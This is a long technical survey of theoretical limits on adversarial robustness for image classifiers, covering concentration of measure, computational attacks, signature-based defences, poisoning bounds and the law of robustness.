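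Boxes gave a poor estimate in a test on artificial data drawn from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions. With 5% error and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the true minimum adversarial risk is 25.95%. The search over half-spaces gave 26.4%, and the search over boxes gave 89.8%. The test favors half-spaces, because they are the optimal sets for this distribution, but it shows that the search can find a good one.

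Unions of balls had already given a low figure for Euclidean distance in 2019, when a region containing 5.1% of CIFAR-10 images grew to contain only 5.8% at a perturbation budget of 0.49.

None of this produces a robust classifier. The classifier behind the 6.3% figure is wrong everywhere in one half-space and right everywhere else, so we would need to know the correct labels to build it. Prescott and colleagues leave open whether any learning method could find a similar classifier.

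### Errors that a classifier would plausibly make

The slowest-growing region may be one where classifiers are unlikely to make mistakes. For example, Zhang and Evans (2021) prove in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that, for two Gaussian classes, this region is a half-space at the far end of one class, where every input is easy to label. Real classifiers err mostly near the boundary between the classes.

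Suppose the two classes have unit variance and means 6 apart. A half-space at the far end containing 1% of all inputs grows to 24% when we expand it by 2. If a linear classifier's boundary is slightly misplaced, so that it also errs on 1% of inputs, the same expansion increases its error region to 32%.

To restrict the search to plausible errors, Zhang and Evans use CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

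1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label).

If 90% of people label an image "cat", the official label, and 8% label it "dog", its uncertainty is 0.18. The uncertainty is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label and 2 when everyone agrees on a different one. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, but the images that leading robust networks got wrong had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23. In networks trained for the comparison, the average uncertainty of misclassified images rose as accuracy improved.

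They therefore searched only for regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17, using unions of balls or, for ℓ∞, of cubes. At a budget of 8/255 and a standard risk of about 8%, this constraint lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%. At a standard risk of 5%, the constraint lowered the estimate only from 92.4% to 91.0%, with a standard deviation of about one point between runs. A larger region has to include more of the ambiguous images, and if these are scattered among ordinary ones, that would explain the difference.

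Zhang and Evans describe 82% as the most one can hope for from a classifier with this error rate. Their method cannot establish this limit, because a region of another shape might satisfy the same constraint and grow less. The threshold of 0.17 is also based on the errors of existing networks, and a future network could make different errors.

Very ambiguous images directly account for few failures. When Zhang and Evans let a robust network abstain on the 2% of images with an uncertainty above 0.7, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The network had misclassified nearly all of those images under attack, but they made up less than 2 percentage points of its 40.5% error rate under attack.

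### Images from a generative model

Searching for slow-growing sets can show that robust error regions exist, but it cannot rule out robust classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues instead calculated their limit on robustness for generated images. They trained generators on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with 100 independent normal variables as input.

Let ω(t) be the furthest apart that two images can be when their noise vectors are t apart. For each class i, write pᵢ for the probability that the classifier gives some other label. Applying Gaussian isoperimetry to the noise vectors outside each class shows that the share of images whose label can change within distance η is at least

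the sum over classes of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + ω⁻¹(η)) − pᵢ.

With ten equally common classes, every pᵢ is 0.9 and Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) is 1.28. Moving the noise vector by 0.16, or 1.6% of its typical length of 10, is then enough to change the label of 10 × (Φ(1.44) − 0.9) = 25% of images. To get a limit on the change in the image itself, Fawzi and colleagues estimated ω from samples, allowing it to fail with a small probability.

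The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images change label, as a share of the typical length of a noise vector or image.

| Attack | Limit for any classifier | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the noise vector | 1.6% | 0.30% | 0.36% |
| Change the image, staying among generated images | 10% | 0.59% | 0.83% |
| Change the image freely | 10% | 0.02% | 0.20% |

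For house numbers, the limit in image space was 36%, while the best network reached 3.1% among generated images and 1.4% for free changes.

The networks come closest to the limit when the attacker changes the noise vector, because that limit does not depend on ω. In image space, ω describes the directions in which the generator stretches distances most, so the limit may be far too high. But part of the gap is due to the networks themselves. Any classifier can be modified to replace its input with the nearest generated image before labelling it. If an attacker moves a generated image by r, the nearest generated image to the result is at most r further away, so the replacement is within 2r of the original. The smallest unrestricted change that alters the modified classifier's label is therefore at least half as large as the smallest such change among generated images. Without this modification,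 it was only about a quarter as large for the adversarially trained network and about a thirtieth for the ordinary one.

The limit also applies to the correct labels, because it concerns changes of label rather than errors. If people use the ten labels equally often, a quarter of the generated CIFAR-10 images must be within 10% of an image that a person would label differently. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people resist small perturbations, natural images cannot be a smooth function of very many independent normal variables. They could be a smooth function of 100 such variables, because the limit is still large at that number.

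They also extend a bound on the mean distance to cover real data. If the generated distribution is within Wasserstein-1 distance δ of the real one, the bound grows by δ. They did not measure δ for either dataset, so the numbers in the table apply only to the generators' images.

### Noise around a single image

We don't need to estimate concentration for one realistic distribution of inputs, noisy copies of a single photograph. If we add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, the copies follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the photograph. The isoperimetric inequality and its limit on the median distance to an error therefore hold exactly, whatever the distribution of photographs is.

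Ford and colleagues compared five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with this limit. For each test image, they drew 1,000 noisy copies, attacked each one and recorded the median distance to an error. The medians were close to the largest possible for the measured error rates, so these networks could become much more robust on noisy images only by making fewer errors on them. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 did reduce these errors, and Ford and colleagues attribute most of its benefit to that reduction.

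The inequality does not bound the distance from the original photograph to the nearest error, because the photograph is a single point at the centre of the distribution. With σ = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions, the errors could in principle be all the points more than 5.71 from the photograph. They would include 1% of the noisy copies, but no attack shorter than 5.71 would succeed on the photograph itself. If the errors instead fill a half-space with the same 1% error rate, the nearest one is only 0.23 from the photograph.

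Trained networks resembled the half-space in that, for most test images, the nearest error was about as far from the clean image as a flat boundary would put it. In one example, noise of typical length 31.4 was added to a panda photograph, and a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest "poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. Another attack found a different wrong label at only 0.024, so an estimate based on one type of error can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any type.

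The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed furthest from the half-space prediction, as its errors were somewhat further away than a flat boundary implies. An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clearer exception because it resisted small attacks better but did not handle noise any better.

Robustness requires low error rates. For half of an image's noisy copies at σ = 0.15 to be at least 0.5 from every error, the error rate on the copies must be at most 0.04%. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with this much noise, and it got 99.9% of noisy training images right but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Concentration explains why such a network has errors close to its noisy inputs, but not why it errs so often on noise that it saw throughout training.

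### Higher resolution

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and concentration might matter more for larger ones. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this with photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and synthetic images, which the networks had to match to one of ten image generators. They scaled every image down to several sizes and trained 16 networks, some of them adversarially, for each size and dataset. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel value at which 90% of attacks succeeded.

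For the most robust network at each size, this figure fell about 6-fold on food, 15-fold on seeds and 23-fold on synthetic images as the width grew from 64 to 400 pixels. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixel values. If we convert the figures to Euclidean distance, the required perturbation actually grew:

| Images | Euclidean distance at 64 × 64 | Euclidean distance at 400 × 400 | Growth |
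|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.97 | 5.22 | 2.6 times |
| Seeds | 2.86 | 4.55 | 1.6 times |
| Synthetic | 0.93 | 1.22 | 1.3 times |

The measured distance grows with image size, but by less than the factor of 6.25 expected if the change per pixel stayed the same. It would not grow at all if the same Euclidean distance were enough at every size, as the cube theorem implies for classes of bounded density.

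Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry or network design causes the decline. The averaging argument for enlarged MNIST digits suggests that geometry does not force it. By the same argument, a classifier that averages 256-by-256 images down to 64 by 64 and passes them to a small network would withstand at least as large a change per pixel as the small network does. It would lose the accuracy that comes from fine detail, and the small network would have to be trained on averaged images, while the study shrank its images differently. Still, on food images, the change per pixel needed to fool the best network at 256 pixels was 3.7 times smaller than at 64, which suggests that the larger networks could have been trained to be more robust.

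### The best networks and the share that concentration explains

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), its CIFAR-10 list for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 contained 98 robust models, all published between 2018 and 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place, with a standard accuracy of about 93.7% and a robust accuracy of about 73.7%. An older copy of the table on Nicholas Carlini's website has a 2023 network in first place, with a robust accuracy of 71.07%. Progress on the leaderboard has therefore been slow, although newer networks not on it may do better.

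We can now compare these networks with the estimates at the same budget.

| Classifier or error region | Standard risk | Adversarial risk | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 5.2% | 6.3% | 1.1 points |
| Region with uncertain labels, smaller | 4.9% | 9.0% | 4.2 points |
| Region with uncertain labels, larger | about 8% | about 18% | about 10 points |
| Best network in 2021 | about 8% | 34% | about 26 points |
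| Leading network in 2026 | 6.3% | 26.3% | 20 points |

Attacks add 20 percentage points to the error rate of the leading network. Concentration alone accounts for about one of them, judging by the half-space. If we also require the errors to fall on images as ambiguous as those that networks get wrong, it accounts for between 4 and 10, and a better search could only lower these figures. The leading network's true adversarial risk may also be higher than 26.3%, since AutoAttack can miss errors. At least half of the increase, and probably much more, therefore has some other cause. Overlap between the classes is not an obvious one, because the matching-based bound for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 samples was zero at this budget.

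The experiments with noise suggest that adversarial vulnerability comes from the networks themselves. The networks' errors are about as far from noisy images as their error rates on noise allow, so those error rates are enough to explain the distance. This leaves unexplained why the networks fail on noisy images that people still recognise.

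## Can an attacker compute the perturbations, and does the argument reach training data?

Concentration of measure proves that a nearby error exists, but an attacker still has to find it. In the earlier example with 10,000 random bits, suppose the errors are the 1% of strings with at most about 4,884 ones. A string with 5,000 ones is then about 116 flips from an error, and there are about 10²⁷³ ways to choose 116 of the bits. An attacker who knows which strings are errors can just turn ones into zeros. One who doesn't, and flips 230 bits at random, succeeds less than once in 100 trillion attempts, because flips from zero to one cancel most of the flips from one to zero.

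In cryptography, a short key that decrypts a message always exists, but the message is secure because finding the key takes too long. A classifier might be protected in the same way if every attack on it needed more than polynomial time, meaning time that grows faster than any fixed power of the input's size.

### Changing one coordinate at a time

When input coordinates are independent and perturbations are measured in Hamming distance, an attacker can compute them in polynomial time against any classifier with a large enough error rate. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) gave the first such attack in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* The attacker must be able to run the classifier on any input, look up the correct label of any input, and draw random values for each coordinate, but does not need the classifier's parameters.

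The attack goes through the coordinates in order. Let p be the probability that the input is an error when the coordinates already processed are fixed and the rest are drawn at random. The attacker estimates p by completing the input many times and counting the errors. At the start, p is the standard risk ε, and at the end it is 0 or 1. The attacker changes a coordinate if some value would raise p by at least a threshold of order 1/√n, or if the current value would lower p by that much. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody adapted this idea from an attack by Kalai, Komargodski and Raz on protocols in which many parties jointly toss a coin.

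To reach an adversarial risk of 1 − δ, the attack needs at most (2/ε)·√(n·ln(2/δ)) changes on average. With 10,000 coordinates and δ = 0.01, the bound is 921 changes for a classifier with 50% error and 4,604 for one with 10% error. With 1% error, the bound exceeds 10,000, so it gives no information. When p starts near zero, a fall too small to trigger a change can take it to zero. Preventing this requires a lower threshold, and so more changes.

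### A budget within a factor of two

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody solved this problem in *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) by comparing ratios instead of differences. For a small number λ, their attack treats each coordinate as follows.

1. If some value would multiply p by at least e^λ, use the value that makes p largest.
2. Otherwise, if the present value would divide p by at least e^λ, replace it with the value that makes p largest.
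3. Otherwise, keep the present value.

If the attacker knows p exactly, it never reaches zero, so every input ends up as an error. To count the changes, we follow ln(1/p), which starts at ln(1/ε) and ends at 0. Averaged over the random values of the next coordinate, p stays the same. Its logarithm falls slightly on average, so chance alone raises ln(1/p), but by at most λ²/2 per coordinate if we cap each fall in p at a factor of e^λ. Each change lowers ln(1/p) by at least λ compared with this capped step. Over n coordinates,

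λ·(average number of changes) − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε).

With λ = √(2·ln(1/ε)/n), the average number of changes is at most √(2n·ln(1/ε)). For 10,000 coordinates and 1% error, this bound is about 303, exactly twice the bound on the mean distance to an error, which is about 152.

The factor is also two if we fix the budget in advance. Optimising λ in the tail bound of Etesami and colleagues shows that 2√(n·ln(1/(εδ))) changes are enough for all but a fraction δ of inputs. That is 607 changes for ε = δ = 0.01, while Talagrand's product bound guarantees an error within 303. (The budget printed at the end of their proof multiplies the two logarithms instead of adding them, and so grows faster than their theorem states.)

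In the example with 10,000 bits, λ is 0.030. Setting the first bit to 0 would raise p from 1% to 1.027%, a factor of e^0.027. Since 0.027 is less than λ, the attack doesn't change that bit. When fewer bits remain, each has more influence on p, and the attack starts setting bits to 0. The attacker doesn't need to know that the error region depends on the number of ones.

The proven attack runs in polynomial time but is impractical in this example. An attacker can only estimate p, and has to give up on inputs for which p becomes too small to estimate. At the accuracy the proof requires, the attack would draw more than 10²⁰ samples per coordinate. A real attack could use far fewer, but the proof's guarantee would no longer apply.

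The random completions are also far from the original input, even though the attacker wants a nearby error. Etesami and colleagues prove that an efficient attack on random bits cannot avoid testing such distant strings if it has to work for every error region that has probability one half. Suppose the attacker tests only strings within the budget. Until the attack succeeds, every test returns "not an error", so the attacker could have written down the list of tests beforehand. No list of polynomial length works for every region, because if the errors form a half-space in a randomly chosen direction, there is a substantial chance that every string on the list misses it.

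### Beyond Hamming distance

Polynomial-time attacks also exist for some other spaces, though not always with the best budget. The table shows how the budgets grow with the dimension n when the error rate and target are fixed.

| Inputs | Distance | Budget within which an error exists | Budget of the polynomial-time attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coordinates | Hamming | √n | √n |
| Standard Gaussian | ℓ1 | √n | √n |
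| Standard Gaussian | Euclidean | constant | n^(1/4), times a power of log n |
| Unit sphere | Euclidean | 1/√n | n^(−1/4), times a power of log n |

For the Gaussian in ℓ1, Etesami and colleagues represent each coordinate by n random bits, whose number of ones is approximately normal, and attack the bits. Their Euclidean result is cruder and relies on changing about √n coordinates. The coordinates of a typical Gaussian input are at most of order √(log n), so these changes move the input by about n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. This is still sublinear in the typical distance between two inputs, which is about √(2n).

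None of these results covers photographs, whose pixels depend on each other. The coordinate-by-coordinate attack extends to sequences in which each value depends on the earlier ones, but changing one value also changes how the later values are drawn, so the result may be far from the original input.

### A task that cryptography protects

Computational hardness can protect against attacks when the coordinates are dependent. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, built a learning task with this protection from digital signatures. A signature is a short string that certifies a message. Computing it requires a secret signing key, but anyone with the matching verification key can check it.

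The construction starts from any task with a vulnerable classifier h. For each input x, it draws a fresh pair of signing and verification keys, signs x, and attaches the signature and the verification key to x. The new classifier returns h(x) if the signature is valid and otherwise reports tampering, which counts as a failure for an attacker who changed the input.

An attacker who moves x to a nearby error x′ now needs a valid signature for x′, which is infeasible to compute without the signing key. The attacker could instead try to replace the verification key with one whose signing key they know. To prevent this, the input stores the verification key in an error-correcting code, so we can recover the key even if a fixed share of the bits change. A polynomial-time attacker who stays within that limit succeeds with a probability at most negligibly above the standard risk of h. An attacker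 with unlimited time can try every possible signature for x′ and needs to change only a few more bits than an attack on h itself would.

A classifier that must always give a label can also be protected, but only on a more artificial task. In this task, the label records whether the attached signature is valid, and the input contains many copies of the signature. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker with a limited budget cannot spoil every copy of a valid signature. If the attacker's computing time is also limited, it cannot forge a valid signature either. With unlimited time, it can forge signatures and turn every 0 into a 1, raising the error from zero to one half under the original-label definition.

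Garg and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Suppose we can efficiently sample the data, train the classifier and check distances. Then we can quickly check whether a given x′ is within the budget and gets a wrong label. If polynomial-time attackers still do noticeably worse than unlimited ones, finding such an x′ must be hard on typical instances, not only on rare ones. A defence that relies on attackers' limited computation would therefore be impossible if P = NP.

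Researchers do not yet know whether computational hardness can protect a natural task such as image classification. Current classifiers do not have this protection, because attackers can find misclassified images close to photographs by ordinary optimisation.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The signature defence assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Garg and colleagues further assume that inversion takes exponential time, so that the signature length grows only like a power of log n.

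In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables n. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses each contain three variables. The new algorithm's running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a simpler refutation appeared a month later.

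The defence still holds after these results. Inverting a function can be written as a 3-SAT problem, but a running time of 2^o(n) can still exceed every polynomial, so ordinary one-way functions may exist. The stronger assumption now fails for functions that can be computed in a number of steps proportional to the length of their input. The formula for inverting such a function has only proportionally many variables, so the new algorithm inverts it in less than exponential time. Functions that take longer to compute give formulas with more variables, and inverting them with the new algorithm may still take exponential time.

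The defence also works without exponential hardness. If we assume only that ordinary one-way functions exist, we can use signatures of length n^0.1, for instance. A polynomial-time attacker still cannot forge them, and an attacker with unlimited computation still needs only a sublinear number of extra changes. Breaking one signature scheme would not refute the theorem, because cryptographers can build signatures from any one-way function. But nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so the theorem remains conditional.

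### A training set as one point

The concentration argument also applies to poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Mahloujifar and colleagues treat a training set of m independently drawn examples as one point in a product space. Each coordinate is a whole labelled example, and the distance is again Hamming distance.

Suppose the learner is deterministic, so that the training set determines the model. Call a model good if its error rate is at most some chosen threshold, and suppose that training produces a good model with probability 1 − δ. Then for any γ between 0 and 1, an attacker can lower this probability to γ by replacing at most

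b = √(m·ln(1/(δγ)))

examples with other correctly labelled ones.

To prove this, let F be the set of correctly labelled training sets that lead to a bad model. Its probability is δ. By the concentration of product spaces, the probability that a random training set is more than b replacements away from F is at most

exp(−b²/m)/δ = δγ/δ = γ.

If the training set is within b replacements of F, the attacker moves it into F, and the learner produces a bad model. Otherwise the attacker does nothing. All the new labels are correct because F contains only correctly labelled sets, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

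With m = 10,000 training examples and δ = γ = 0.01, the attacker needs 303 replacements, or 3% of the data, to lower the chance of a good model from 99% to 1%. With a million examples, the attacker needs 3,035 replacements, only 0.3% of the data. An attacker who can vary the number of replacements between training sets can eliminate good models with √(m·ln(1/δ)/2) replacements on average, which is 152 for the smaller set.

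The attacker can also target one test input. If 1% of random training sets of this size produce a model that mislabels it, 303 replacements raise the probability of this mistake to 99%. The proof is the same, except that F now contains the training sets that lead to this mistake.

The independence assumption is much more plausible for training examples than for the features of a test input. Pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent, but theories of learning routinely assume that training examples are independent draws, and some methods of collecting data come close to this.

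### What the poisoning attacker needs

The theorem can fail for a learner that uses random numbers, as most neural network training does. If every training set leads to a bad model with probability 1%, replacing training examples doesn't change that probability. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the proof still works for any undesirable property of the training set itself, such as leading to a bad model at least half the time. But some training sets must have this property before the attack, and the probability of drawing one takes the place of δ.

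The attacker in the proof also sees the whole training set before choosing the replacements. The coordinate-by-coordinate attacks don't require this. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody apply theirs to examples that arrive one at a time, and the attacker decides about each before seeing the next. With the ratio-based rule of Etesami and colleagues, 607 replacements are enough for the training set of 10,000 examples. But to estimate p for each example, the attacker now has to repeatedly complete the training set at random, train a model on it and measure the model's error. For a large network, even one training run takes a lot of computation.

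Another limit is that an attack can make a model very likely to cross an error threshold without making it much worse. If 1% of training sets lead to a model with more than 5% error, the attack makes such a model almost certain, but its error might be only 5.1%. Etesami and colleagues note that this is why their attacks do not contradict known defences against poisoning, some of which guarantee a limit on the model's error rate.

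## How large must a model be to fit its data smoothly?

Concentration of measure also limits how well a smooth model can fit a random training set. A model that reproduces noisy labels without changing its output abruptly between nearby inputs needs far more parameters than one that only has to reproduce the labels. Here n is the number of training examples, d the dimension of an input and p the number of parameters.

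### From smoothness to robustness

Let f be a model that outputs a number whose sign gives the label. Its Lipschitz constant L is the largest possible ratio of the change in output to the distance the input moves. Moving an input by r changes the output by at most L·r, so no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/L can change the label of x. If f(x) = 0.8 and L = 2, the label stays the same for any perturbation shorter than 0.4.

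Although a small L guarantees robustness, a large L means only that f is steep somewhere, perhaps in a region that inputs almost never reach. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) notes that a model can fit its training data even if its average squared slope is exponentially small. A lower bound on L therefore limits the robustness we can certify from L, but the actual distances to errors may be larger than the certified ones.

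### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke scale the inputs to a length of about 1. They assume that every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L satisfies, for all t ≥ 0,

Pr[|f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t] ≤ 2·exp(−d·t²/(2c·L²)).

This condition is called c-isoperimetry and is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the transport inequality T1(c/d). A Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate satisfies it with c = 1, and the uniform distributions on the sphere and on a suitably scaled cube satisfy it with other constants.

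The labels y lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise. The noise level σ² is the average variance of y once x is known, which is also the lowest mean squared error that any prediction can have on new data. The theorem concerns models that do better than this on their training data. With high probability, every model in a class with p bounded parameters whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε satisfies

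L ≥ (ε/σ)·√(nd/p), up to constant and logarithmic factors.

Fitting n labels generally takes about n parameters, but this law implies that fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d takes about nd parameters.

For 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, √(nd/p) is about 55 for a model with 50,000 parameters, 3.9 for one with 10 million, and 1 for one with 154 million. Where the output is 1, a model with L = 3.9 is guaranteed to keep the same label up to a distance of 0.26, which is 18% of the typical distance of 1.41 between inputs. With L = 55, the guarantee covers 1.3% of that distance.

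These figures show how L scales but are not proved bounds. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants, which divide the result by 512 and multiply p by at least 3.9. In this example, that version guarantees no more than L ≥ 0.004, even when the labels are pure noise and the model fits them exactly. Fitting just two inputs with opposite labels at the typical distance already requires L ≥ 1.41.

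The rate is nearly the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke describe a model that stores every training input with its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. Near a stored input it outputs the stored label, and the output fades to zero further away. We can save parameters by first projecting all inputs onto a fixed subspace of dimension p/n, which in the example leaves 200 numbers per image. The projection shrinks distances by a factor of about √(3072/200) = 3.9, so the output has to change 3.9 times as steeply.

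Such a model outputs zero for almost every new input, so it is useless for prediction. Every smooth model has a similar problem if the inputs form a single concentrated cluster. For Gaussian inputs, the outputs of a model with L = 3.9 have a standard deviation of at most 3.9/55 = 0.07, far too little to distinguish two equally common classes labelled −1 and 1. A smooth model can predict such labels only if the classes form separate clusters. The theorem also covers this case, provided that each cluster has an isoperimetric distribution and there are far fewer clusters than training examples.

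### Why a smooth function rarely matches noise

Suppose the labels are fair coin flips between −1 and 1, and fix one L-Lipschitz function f before drawing the data. To fit every label, f must equal 1 on about half of the inputs and −1 on the others. Points where f = 1 are at least 2/L away from points where f = −1, and in a concentrated space two sets that far apart cannot both be large.

The mean of f differs by at least 1 from one of the two label values. By the isoperimetry assumption, f takes that value with probability at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)). To fit all the labels, f must take that value at about n/2 independent inputs, so the probability of a fit is at most exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

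For a class of N functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, N·exp(−nd/L²). This bound is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/ln N).

A class with p real parameters contains infinitely many functions, but a finite grid of parameter values approximates all of them if the parameters are bounded and small changes to them barely change the output. The number of grid points, N, grows exponentially with p, so ln N is p times a logarithmic factor, and the bound becomes √(nd/p) up to that factor.

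To handle models that fit only approximately, Bubeck and Sellke split each label into its average g(x) and the noise z. Expanding the squared error shows that if the training error is σ² − ε, the average of z·f(x) over the training set is almost always at least ε/4. For a fixed f, the variation of f around its mean typically contributes only about σL/√(nd) to this average. Among about e^p functions, the largest contribution is about √p times the typical size. Reaching ε/4 therefore requires an L of order (ε/σ)·√(nd/p).

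### Noise, bounded parameters and depth

Without label noise, a small smooth model may fit all the data. In the earlier example of two unit spheres with centres 10 apart, one linear function with d + 1 parameters separates any number of examples.

A little noise changes this only slightly. For an exact fit, ε equals σ², so the factor ε/σ is σ. If the labels are −1 and 1 and a random 1% of them are flipped, σ is about 0.2, and the figure of 3.9 falls to 0.78. The law also doesn't apply if training stops once the model's error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that Rice, Wong and Kolter had already found that such early stopping helps robustness in practice.

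The limit on parameter size is necessary because a single unbounded number can encode any choice from an enormous list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter and a very contrived activation function. L is at most of order d^(3/2) for every value of the parameter. Yet for up to 2^d/100 random labels, some value of the parameter almost always fits at least three quarters of them. If the law held for this network with p = 1, L would have to grow exponentially with d.

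Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that a two-layer network with m neurons that fits random labels has an L of order at least √(n/m), however large its weights are. Such a network has about md parameters, so this is the same rate. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for activation functions made of straight pieces, including ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

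The output of a ReLU network of this kind bends along one flat boundary per neuron. Bends along different boundaries cannot cancel each other, and the slope in any direction stays between −L and L, so each bend changes the slope by at most 2L, even if the network produces it with enormous weights that nearly cancel. Shmalo can therefore approximate the functions themselves with a finite list instead of approximating the weights. This argument fails for smooth activation functions, for which part of the conjecture is still open.

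For networks with D layers, Bubeck and Sellke obtain a lower bound of √(nd/(Dp)) on the Lipschitz constant L. The factor D appears because a deep network's output can change more sharply when its parameters change. It almost disappears if the product of the layers' norms, which is an upper bound on L, grows no faster than a power of the network's size. Bubeck and Sellke leave open whether depth gives a real advantage.

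The law still applies to a large network that is compressed after training. If only s of its p parameters are non-zero, roughly s·ln p replaces p, so the original size helps only logarithmically.

### Large models can still be fragile

The law gives a model size that is necessary for robustness but not always sufficient. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli on random-features models, which compute fixed random features of the input and train only the final layer. By their measure of sensitivity, these models stay non-robust however many parameters they have. For certain models based on the neural tangent kernel, a linear approximation to network training, about nd parameters are enough for robustness.

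A model that fits its training data smoothly may still fail on new data. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the law and robust accuracy on new inputs a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies one part of it. If a model has mean squared training error R, an attacker with budget b can raise that error to at most (√R + L·b)². On new data, no model can have a mean squared error below σ², even without an attacker.

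Suppose a random 10% of the labels are flipped, so that σ² = 0.36, and a model with L = 3.9 fits them all exactly. Under attack with a budget of 0.05, its error is at most 0.04 on the training data and at least 0.36 on new data. More parameters could lower L but could not close this gap, because it comes from fitting the noise.

### MNIST and ImageNet in 2021

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who had adversarially trained networks of different sizes on the 60,000 MNIST digits. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Counting all 784 pixels as dimensions gives an nd of 47 million, but handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways. Published estimates put their effective dimension slightly above 10. Bubeck and Sellke allowed a range of 15 to 150, which puts nd between about 1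 million and 10 million.

ImageNet has 14 million photographs of about 200,000 values each. Bubeck and Sellke guessed that its effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of values, and estimated that a smooth fit would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion, so they suggested that robust models might not exist yet because networks were too small.

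Bubeck and Sellke described their comparison of the law with MNIST experiments as highly speculative, and it is weak evidence for the law. The effective dimension was uncertain by a factor of ten, so the law could have matched a wide range of results. The experiments measured accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attacks, while the law concerns training error and Euclidean distance. MNIST labels also contain little noise, so they had to treat the test error of good models as the noise level.

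The effective dimension matters just as much for the example with 50,000 images. If it were 20 instead of 3,072, √(nd/p) would be 0.32 instead of 3.9, and 10 million parameters would be more than enough.

### Data without isoperimetry

Real images do not seem to concentrate like a high-dimensional Gaussian. When expanded by a Euclidean distance of 0.49, the CIFAR-10 region that Mahloujifar and colleagues found grew only from 5.1% to 5.8% of the images. It would have grown to at least 26% under a Gaussian with 3,072 independent coordinates of equal variance and a total variance no larger than the pixel range allows. The images might still be a mixture of concentrated clusters, and the law also covers such mixtures.

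*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), by Wu, Huang and Zhang, removes the isoperimetry assumption and requires only that the inputs are bounded. One of its bounds has order √(n/p), which is the original rate without the factor of √d, so that factor comes entirely from concentration. In the example, this bound is 0.07.

A second bound has order n^(1/d) and does not depend on the number of parameters. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound is almost uninformative unless the dimension is small. More and colleagues obtain the same order for the loss under attack. For models with small errors, their bound also depends on the attacker's budget. Their bound applies to all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, so it cannot show how large a model has to be.

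### A law for classifiers

The Lipschitz constant L is an awkward measure for a classifier that uses only the sign of a score, because dividing the score by 100 divides L by 100 but changes no label. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, March 2026) replaces L with class stability, the mean distance from an input to the nearest point with a different predicted label. Class stability is the mean robustness under the prediction-change definition.

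Their law applies when a classifier's training error is at least ε below the lowest true error of any classifier in its class. If p ≥ n and the dimension is high, class stability is then at most of order

(1/ε)·√(c·p/(nd)).

Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in a finite class. For stability not to shrink as d grows, p must again be of order nd. The result also covers classifiers with discontinuous scores, such as networks whose internal values are rounded to a few levels.

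For infinite classes, von Berg and colleagues need a stronger measure, because a tiny change in the parameters can flip every label. For example, the score w·tanh(x) changes sign almost everywhere when w goes from slightly above zero to slightly below. They therefore use the average absolute score divided by its Lipschitz constant L. This ratio never exceeds the class stability, by the same argument that shows a small Lipschitz constant gives robustness. The same limit applies to the ratio, up to logarithmic factors.

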